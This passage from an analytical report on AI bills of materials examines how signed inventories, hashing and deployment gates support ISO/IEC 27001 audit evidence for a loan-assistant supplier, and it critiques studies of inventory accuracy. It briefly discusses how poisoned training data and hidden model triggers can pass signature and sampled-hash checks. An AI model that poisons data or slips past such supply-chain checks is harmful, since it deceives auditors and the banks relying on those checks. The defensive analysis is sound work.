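Safronov and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that CycloneDX and SPDX lack such links and cannot verify whether components have changed. The CycloneDX entry for the loan model refers to its dataset, includes hashes of both and can carry a signature. SPDX 3 has a package type for datasets. TAIBOM differs in that signing every object is part of its design, whereas the supplier could leave its CycloneDX file unsigned.

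The paper also presents TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning. Hashes can reveal changes made to the loan applications after the supplier signed them. But if a bank's data contained false records from the start, the supplier would sign the poisoned dataset and every later check would pass. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure", and that the scheme depends on trustworthy data providers and signers.

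TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing an attestation. If the supplier learns in March that a dataset it signed in September was poisoned, the September signature will remain mathematically valid. Until such a procedure exists, the supplier should keep its own list of withdrawn hashes and check every model against it.

Very large datasets are another difficulty, because computing a full hash requires reading all the data. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing a sample instead. That would detect widespread corruption but would probably miss a small, deliberate change. If an attacker alters 10 blocks in a dataset of a million and the program hashes a random 1% of the blocks, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Poisoning can consist of a few records, so the supplier should hash its whole dataset, which is small enough that this takes little computation.

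### A deployment gate that reads the AIBOM

All these checks can run after the supplier deploys a model, when customers may already be using it. A deployment gate runs them before deployment and blocks any model that fails.

The engineer Vladimir Mikhalev built one for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines. As Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes it, the gate lets a model load only if it meets four conditions:

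- The model comes from the site's own store, and the request identifies it by hash.
- The operator's key has signed the model.
- The operator's key has also signed an AIBOM for it.
- The AIBOM lists a model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

In one test, the gate refused a model that had a valid signature from the trusted key because its AIBOM listed GPL version 3, a license the site does not allow. With only the first two rules, the gate would have let the model load.

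Mikhalev tests the gate every day and after every change with seven deployments. The gate must accept the one valid deployment and refuse the other six, each of which has a planted fault, for the right reason. This is much better audit evidence than a screenshot of the settings. An auditor could pick any date in the past six months and see whether the control worked that day, which also answers KPMG's objection to the "test of one".

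Mikhalev's published licence rule passes an AIBOM if at least one of its models has a permitted licence, so a GPL model would get through if the file also listed an MIT model. The rule would also reject the supplier's loan-model AIBOM even if the model's licence were permitted, because it looks for models among the file's components, while the supplier's file describes the loan model in its metadata, as CycloneDX allows. A gate and the AIBOMs it reads therefore have to follow the same conventions.

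The gate also checks only the declared licence. If an engineer enters "MIT" for a GPL model and signs the file, the model will load. Zhang and colleagues describe research that uses AIBOMs to check licences across the AI supply chain and record approved and prohibited uses. Such a record would help the supplier if its base model's licence restricted use in lending, but somebody would still have to read the licence correctly.

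The supplier could add a rule that blocks new weights unless a signed approval includes their hash. The scheduled job could still retrain the model every quarter, but it could not deploy the result until a named person had approved it. The rule would not help with the commercial model, because the provider's new weights never pass through the supplier's machines.

### Which gaps in ISO/IEC 27001 evidence the fields close

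In the table below, a field closes a gap if the supplier can record the missing fact in it and an auditor can check that fact. It narrows the gap if this works for only part of the problem, and leaves the gap if the important fact remains unknown. The verdicts assume that the supplier runs the checks, because an AIBOM can't close a gap unless someone compares it with the real system.

The fields help most with files that the supplier holds, and least with other companies' systems and with how a model behaves.

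| Control | Gap | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.9 | Unlisted models, datasets, prompts and embeddings | Closes | Each has an entry that an auditor can compare with an independent list |
| A.5.12 | Integrity of public weights; sensitivity of trained models | Narrows | Hashes reveal altered weights and datasets carry a classification, but somebody must still classify the model |
| A.5.19, A.5.20 | Developers with no contract; behaviour of hosted models | Leaves | Naming a developer does not create an agreement |
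| A.5.21 | Origin of weights and data; hidden behaviour | Narrows | Lineage and attestations help trace the files, but not what a model will do |
| A.5.22, A.5.23 | Unannounced changes to hosted models | Leaves | The version field contains only the provider's label |
| A.5.32 | Permission to train; the developer's rights in its data | Narrows | Licence fields record the terms, but not whether the developer had the right to use its data |
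| A.5.34, A.8.10 | Personal data in weights and embeddings | Narrows | Links between datasets and models show what to retrain, but the data remains until then |
| A.8.8 | Weaknesses with no CVE number | Narrows | Lineage identifies affected releases, and CSAF can describe the weakness, once somebody finds it |
| A.8.9 | The supplier's prompt templates and retrieval settings | Closes | Hashes and snapshots reveal changes from the approved release |
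| A.8.9 | The provider's hidden settings | Leaves | The supplier cannot see them |
| A.8.15 | Details behind an output | Narrows | The combined hash links the output to its inventory and settings, but retrieved documents and tool requests need logs |
| A.8.16 | Slow drift; a baseline that is already poisoned | Leaves | An inventory does not track behaviour over time |
| A.8.25 to A.8.28 | Threats outside the standard methods; behaviour from weights | Leaves | A component list shows what to analyse, but somebody must still identify the threats |
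| A.8.29, A.8.30 | Untested inputs and unknown triggers; base models nobody commissioned | Leaves | The fields contain results only from tests that somebody ran |
| A.8.31 | Real personal data in the training environment | Leaves | A sensitivity label does not show who can read the data |
| A.8.32 | Scheduled retraining | Closes | A gate can refuse new weights whose hash has no signed approval |
| A.8.32 | New documents in a retrieval index | Narrows | A new hash shows that the index changed, but not whether anybody reviewed the documents |
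| A.8.32 | Changes by a model provider | Leaves | The new weights never reach the supplier's gate |

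## How complete, accurate and widely used AI inventories are

An AIBOM can close a gap in the supplier's evidence only if its entries are right. Researchers have measured how often inventory tools omit or misname ordinary software libraries, but they have much less data on such errors for models and datasets.

### Measures of accuracy

To measure an inventory, somebody first needs a reliable reference list of what the product contains, such as the record of loaded components in the loan assistant's completeness check. The three shares from that check also have technical names:

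- The capture rate is the share captured: 147 of 150, or 98%.
- The false-negative rate is the share missing: 3 of 150, or 2%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of entries that are extra: 9 of 156, or about 6%.

Radanliev and colleagues use these definitions in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*. Other researchers call the capture rate "recall" and report "precision", the share of entries that are on the reference list. Precision here is 94%. Statisticians usually define the false-positive rate differently, as the share of absent items that are wrongly listed. For an inventory, that would mean counting every library the assistant does not use.

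All three figures depend on the reference list. If that list also included 150 libraries that developers use only for testing, and none of them appeared in the inventory, the inventory's capture rate would fall to 49% even though neither the product nor the inventory had changed.

### Two tests of AIBOM tools

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials*, Radanliev and colleagues tested a tool on 17 data-analysis workflows containing 6,520 software components. It checked the components against two public databases and found 181 different vulnerabilities, which led to 51 critical alerts. In a benchmark against two established scanners, its precision was 96.2% and its recall 91.4%.

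These percentages measure how well the tool matched components to known vulnerabilities, not how accurate the inventory is. If they apply to the 181 vulnerabilities, about 7 were false alarms and the tool missed about 16 real ones. The authors attribute most of the misses to undeclared components, such as system libraries, and to unclear version numbers in older containers. They do not explain how they decided which matches were correct. If they relied on the other two scanners, a vulnerability that all three tools missed would not have counted as a miss.

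The study's design also included a measure of completeness (the share of dependencies and model details that the tool captured), but the paper gives no result for it. A bank therefore cannot tell from the 96.2% figure how likely such a tool is to omit a fine-tuned model.

Analysts' average time for each check fell from 110 minutes to 41 because the tool checked formats, compared dependencies and looked up vulnerabilities. The paper does not give the number of analysts or checks behind these averages. It also does not compare how many faults people found with and without the tool, so it is unclear whether the faster checks missed more faults, such as poisoned models.

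The second test, in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, compared a three-agent system with three older tools. ReproZip packages an experiment so that others can rerun it, SciUnit tests scientific models, and ProvStore stores records of where data came from. All four anonymised data, processed data and trained simple models. Radanliev and colleagues then repeated the jobs and measured how closely the results matched.

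| System | Combined score | Identical output | Equivalent output | Same software environment | Same vulnerability statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agent AIBOM system | 98.6% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ReproZip | 87.4% | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% | Not applicable |
| SciUnit | 73.2% | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% | Not applicable |
| ProvStore | 61.8% | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% | Not applicable |

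The combined score favours the paper's system because it counts vulnerability statements, which the other tools were never meant to produce. The paper acknowledges this problem and gives the separate scores to correct it. ReproZip scores only about five points lower than the paper's system on rebuilding the software environment.

The combined scores are also inconsistent with the separate ones, so they are best ignored. The paper describes its own system's combined score as a weighted average of the four separate scores. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest score in it, but ProvStore's combined score is 61.8% and its highest separate score is 57.8%.

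The paper also tests the system with one agent removed at a time. Without the agent that records the software before a job starts, the false-negative rate rose by "14%". The paper does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise of 14 percentage points (for example, from 2% to 16%) or a relative increase of 14% (for example, from 50% to 57%). Without the agent that watches the running job, the system missed components loaded late, and without the third agent, reviewers were left with an unfiltered list of vulnerabilities. The paper gives no figures for these two effects.

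Radanliev and colleagues conclude that ordinary automation could not replace the agents. Their experiment does not test this, because they removed each function instead of giving it to a conventional script. All three agents follow fixed rules, so a well-written script might do the same work.

Both studies used controlled or replayed jobs. The authors argue that legal and contractual restrictions make it hard to compare systems across working institutions, which is a fair reason to start in a laboratory. But neither paper reports that an accredited auditor examined an inventory and accepted it as evidence. In the 17-workflow study, leaders of two research projects judged the records sufficient for ISO/IEC 27001 audit logs, and one of those projects developed the framework that the tool was built to fit. Security auditors attended workshops that influenced the design of the three-agent system's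 review screen, but advising on a design is much less demanding than relying on the result in an audit.

### Inventory tools disagree about the same software

The best independent evidence concerns ordinary libraries, which should be the easiest components to list. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular inventory generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. The reference list came from lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library a project installs.

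| Result | Syft | Trivy | cdxgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript libraries listed | 43.78% | 32.71% | 98.72% |
| Rust libraries listed | 100% | 83.85% | 99.34% |
| Rust libraries listed without a lockfile | None | None | 3.2% |
| JavaScript entries with a hash | 0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| JavaScript entries with a licence | 60.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| Entries naming the supplier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The JavaScript reference list includes libraries that developers use only for building and testing. Syft and Trivy often leave these out, so their low figures do not mean that they usually fail to find libraries. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production libraries and none of the 4,930 development ones. In another, which used a different package manager, it listed both kinds in full. Because of a fault in its exclusion rule, Trivy can leave out a development library but keep a second library that the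 first one brought in, and record the second as though the product used it directly.

Whether an inventory should include development libraries depends on its purpose. A bank that wants to know which vulnerable code runs in the loan assistant does not need them, but a supplier protecting its build process does. The LiteLLM attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM ran only while building its software, so an inventory of the finished package would not have revealed the danger. Prado and colleagues reasonably recommend keeping both a development and a deployment inventory, with a standard label for each component's role.

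The most worrying result came from projects without lockfiles, where Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories and gave no warning. A supplier could attach one of these empty files to its Cyber Resilience Act documentation and believe it had met the SBOM requirement.

Tools can also find the same library but identify it differently. Trivy recorded one library as version 0.1.3, cdxgen used a 40-character code identifying a particular change to its source code, and Syft used a long web address. A vulnerability scanner that searches for version 0.1.3 might recognise only Trivy's entry.

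The study covers popular projects in two programming languages, but not Python, the main language for AI development. Research on Python software has found similar problems. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison of four tools on 7,876 repositories, in which the tools disagreed about components and their dependencies. For Python projects, one tool listed an average of 13.71% of libraries more than once. In another study they cite, only 7% of the SBOM files from a group of open-source projects contained all the fields on the 2021 US list.

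Radanliev and colleagues got different results from two scans of the same project. A scan of the project's folder reported a vulnerability in PyTorch, a library for training and running AI models. A scan of an SBOM made from the project did not, because the two scans covered different sets of packages. They recommend scanning the SBOM, because this removed two other warnings, and then investigating PyTorch separately, which a supplier in a hurry could easily skip.

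The loan-assistant supplier can catch many of these errors by running two generators and checking every difference between their inventories. It should also record each tool's version, because updates change the results. Earlier versions of Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories from one common type of JavaScript lockfile, but the versions that Prado and colleagues tested produced partial ones.

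### What public model pages leave out

The main difficulty with models is that much of the information was never published in a form that a tool can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It used OWASP's free generator, which reads each model's public page and files.

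| Information in the AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any text in the description field | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

More than a quarter of the models had no licence listed in their AIBOM, and about three-fifths had no dataset listed. Only 6,373 models, or 6.5%, had a licence, a dataset and a link to a research paper, while 19% had none of the three. A company choosing a base model for its product could use these fields as a first filter.

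Almost every AIBOM had text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder, so counting filled fields is a poor measure. A deployment gate that checks only whether the field is empty would accept nearly all of the AIBOMs.

The zeros should be interpreted more cautiously. Intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics were absent from all 97,940 files, but developers do write about these subjects on model pages, so the generator probably failed to extract the text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may have affected which fields appeared. Their figures show what a company gets by running this generator alone, and a person who read the same pages would probably fill in more. In the SPDX group's company trial, automatic tools could fill 40% of the fields for other companies' models, which also suggests that substantial manual work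 is needed.

The generator also scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31 and the highest 68.7. Every file received 20 points for basic items that describe the file rather than the model, such as the format's name and a serial number. The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include a hash of the weights or the name of a base model. An AIBOM could therefore score highly without helping an auditor confirm which weights are in production.

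### What hosted-model providers disclose

For a hosted model, the supplier depends on what the provider chooses to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

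The fall from 58 overstates how much developers have cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the new edition raised the standard for several indicators, and the set of companies assessed also changed. But developers did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

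The index also covers subjects such as energy use and economic effects, so an average of 41 does not mean that 41% of an AIBOM's fields would be filled. Training data was among the least disclosed subjects, so the dataset entries for a commercial model will often have to be "unknown". Publishing the weights does not solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer open models, but they averaged only 30 on the index.

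Test results are easier to obtain, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task. If the supplier copies a provider's score into its AIBOM, it should name the source and add results from its own letter-writing tests.

### Facts about training that disappear

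If the supplier overwrites its training data every quarter, it cannot later use a model's weights to prove which applications it trained the model on two years ago. Training repeatedly adjusts the same weights in response to many records, so nobody can recover the complete dataset from the final weights. Membership inference may suggest that a particular application was in the data, but it can be wrong, and the investigator must already have the application to test.

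The supplier might try to confirm a guess by training again on an old backup and comparing hashes. The hashes can differ even if the backup is the right one, because training usually involves random choices, and computers working in parallel may add numbers in a slightly different order, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in one weight gives the file a different hash. Radanliev and colleagues therefore recommend recording the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), the numerical precision and the hardware. The supplier can then explain differences between two runs, even if it cannot produce identical files.

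They also propose marking an incomplete AIBOM as "partially attested" and adding the missing details later. This works when those details are still recorded somewhere, such as in a contract or a training log. If nobody recorded which version of the dataset the training job used, a later entry can only be based on memory, and the supplier should label it that way.

### Agents that load tools while running

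As Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, an AIBOM does not change when an agent briefly uses outside tools. Suppose the supplier lets the loan assistant search an online directory of tools. At 10:02 the assistant connects to an address-checking service, sends it an applicant's address and disconnects. The inventories from that morning and that evening are identical, and neither lists the service that received personal data.

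Monitoring the running system helps only if it covers network connections. The three-agent system's record of loaded modules would miss both the address checker and the commercial model. None of the jobs in that study involved an AI agent choosing its own tools, so its results do not show how well the method would work when one does.

A practical solution is for the supplier to approve 12 tools, list them in the AIBOM with their versions, and block every other connection. The AIBOM then shows which tools the assistant could use, and a log records the ones it used for each loan application. This removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it is sensible for lending. A remote tool can still change while its address stays the same, so the supplier also needs the contract terms and repeated tests that it uses for the commercial model.

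### Buyers who receive inventories and do nothing

Even an accurate AIBOM has no effect if the bank never uses it. Radanliev and colleagues report that organisations outside the software industry often do not know what to do with the SBOMs they receive. Their evidence comes from conversations at meetings and conferences, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Still, the reason they give is persuasive: a bank that investigates every listed vulnerability will waste most of its time on harmless ones.

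They also cite an estimate that about 27,000 organisations were using Dependency-Track, a free tool for analysing SBOMs, in 2022. The tool's creator divided 202 million monthly requests to a vulnerability database by an assumed 250 requests a day from each organisation. If the true average were 500, the estimate would halve. Most of these users were probably software developers checking their own products, so the figure is little evidence of how many buyers use SBOMs, and it doesn't cover AIBOMs. The Hugging Face study doesn't measure AIBOM use either, because the researchers generated all 97,940 AIBOMs themselves.

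VEX statements help by sparing buyers from investigating harmless vulnerabilities. Radanliev and colleagues also propose a review screen that first shows a simple result, such as "Environment Drift Detected", and reveals technical details only on request. They suggest introducing the checks gradually, at first only recording problems without blocking anything. They have not yet completed a formal study of whether reviewers understand the screen.

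A bank should decide what it will do with an AIBOM before requesting one. At a minimum, it needs a named person to receive each new version and a tool that can search all of them. A small bank without either would get more from a contract that requires the supplier to warn it about affected models.

### Trade secrets and attackers

Suppliers have good reasons to be careful about sharing a full inventory. A competitor could learn from it which base model the loan assistant uses, which companies supply its data and how the supplier prepares that data. An attacker could look up known flaws in the exact library versions it lists, or use internal network addresses to plan the next step after breaking in.

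Radanliev and colleagues' system has three levels of access to the inventory. Ordinary reviewers see a redacted version with the components relevant to their decision. Security auditors see the full inventory, with hashes and vulnerability statements. Only administrators can export it for a regulator, and two people must approve access to any full copy. The system records which fields it redacted, so an auditor can check that nobody used redaction to hide an inconvenient component.

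The loan-assistant supplier could adapt this by sending every bank a list of models, datasets, outside services and licences, letting a bank's security team inspect library versions under a confidentiality agreement, and showing the remaining details to an independent auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the two shorter lists match the full one.

The proposed redaction removes some sensitive values and replaces others with hashes, but a hash hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. If the supplier's operating system is one of 500 published builds, an attacker can hash all 500 names and find the match almost instantly. The supplier should delete such values from the redacted copy or use a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key.

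Redaction also makes an inventory less useful. Radanliev and colleagues keep package names and versions in the reviewers' copy because people need them to find vulnerabilities, but attackers want them for the same reason. If the supplier removes them, the bank has to ask whether each new flaw affects the assistant. For software that banks install themselves, keeping the inventory secret adds little protection, because an attacker who obtains a copy of the software can identify many of its libraries anyway. Restricting access makes more sense for the supplier's own servers and training systems, which are harder for outsiders to examine.

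The supplier can also reduce the risk by keeping fewer inventories. The proposed system deletes inventories for failed or withdrawn analyses once their hashes are in the audit log. The supplier could do the same with inventories for abandoned experiments, while keeping the inventory of every released model for as long as the law requires.

### Cost to small suppliers

Computing power is a small part of the resources that AI inventories require. In the 17-workflow study, checking an inventory of about 300 components against vulnerability databases took 2.3 seconds on average. The three-agent system used about 4% of a processor's capacity and less than 300 MB of memory.

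Collecting the information takes people much longer. *AIGen* (2026) describes companies whose records are spread across unconnected systems, and argues that common experiment-tracking tools do not produce formal AIBOMs. It proposes copying structured data directly and using a language model to extract the rest from ordinary documents. This could save a small supplier many hours, but the model may also invent a plausible licence or dataset name to fill a gap. Somebody would need to check each extracted entry against its source document, and the AIBOM should identify which entries came from the model.

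None of these studies gives a total cost for a small company, but the review times allow a rough comparison. A company that saves 69 minutes on each of four retrainings a year would save less than five hours, too little to justify an elaborate automated system. A research centre that reviews 20 analyses a week would save about 1,200 hours a year at the same rate.

The loan-assistant supplier should therefore begin with a free generator that lists its libraries and a short script that saves the hash, dataset version, base model and licence at the end of each training run. It can give the same AIBOM to every customer, which will take less work than answering separate questionnaires from ten banks.
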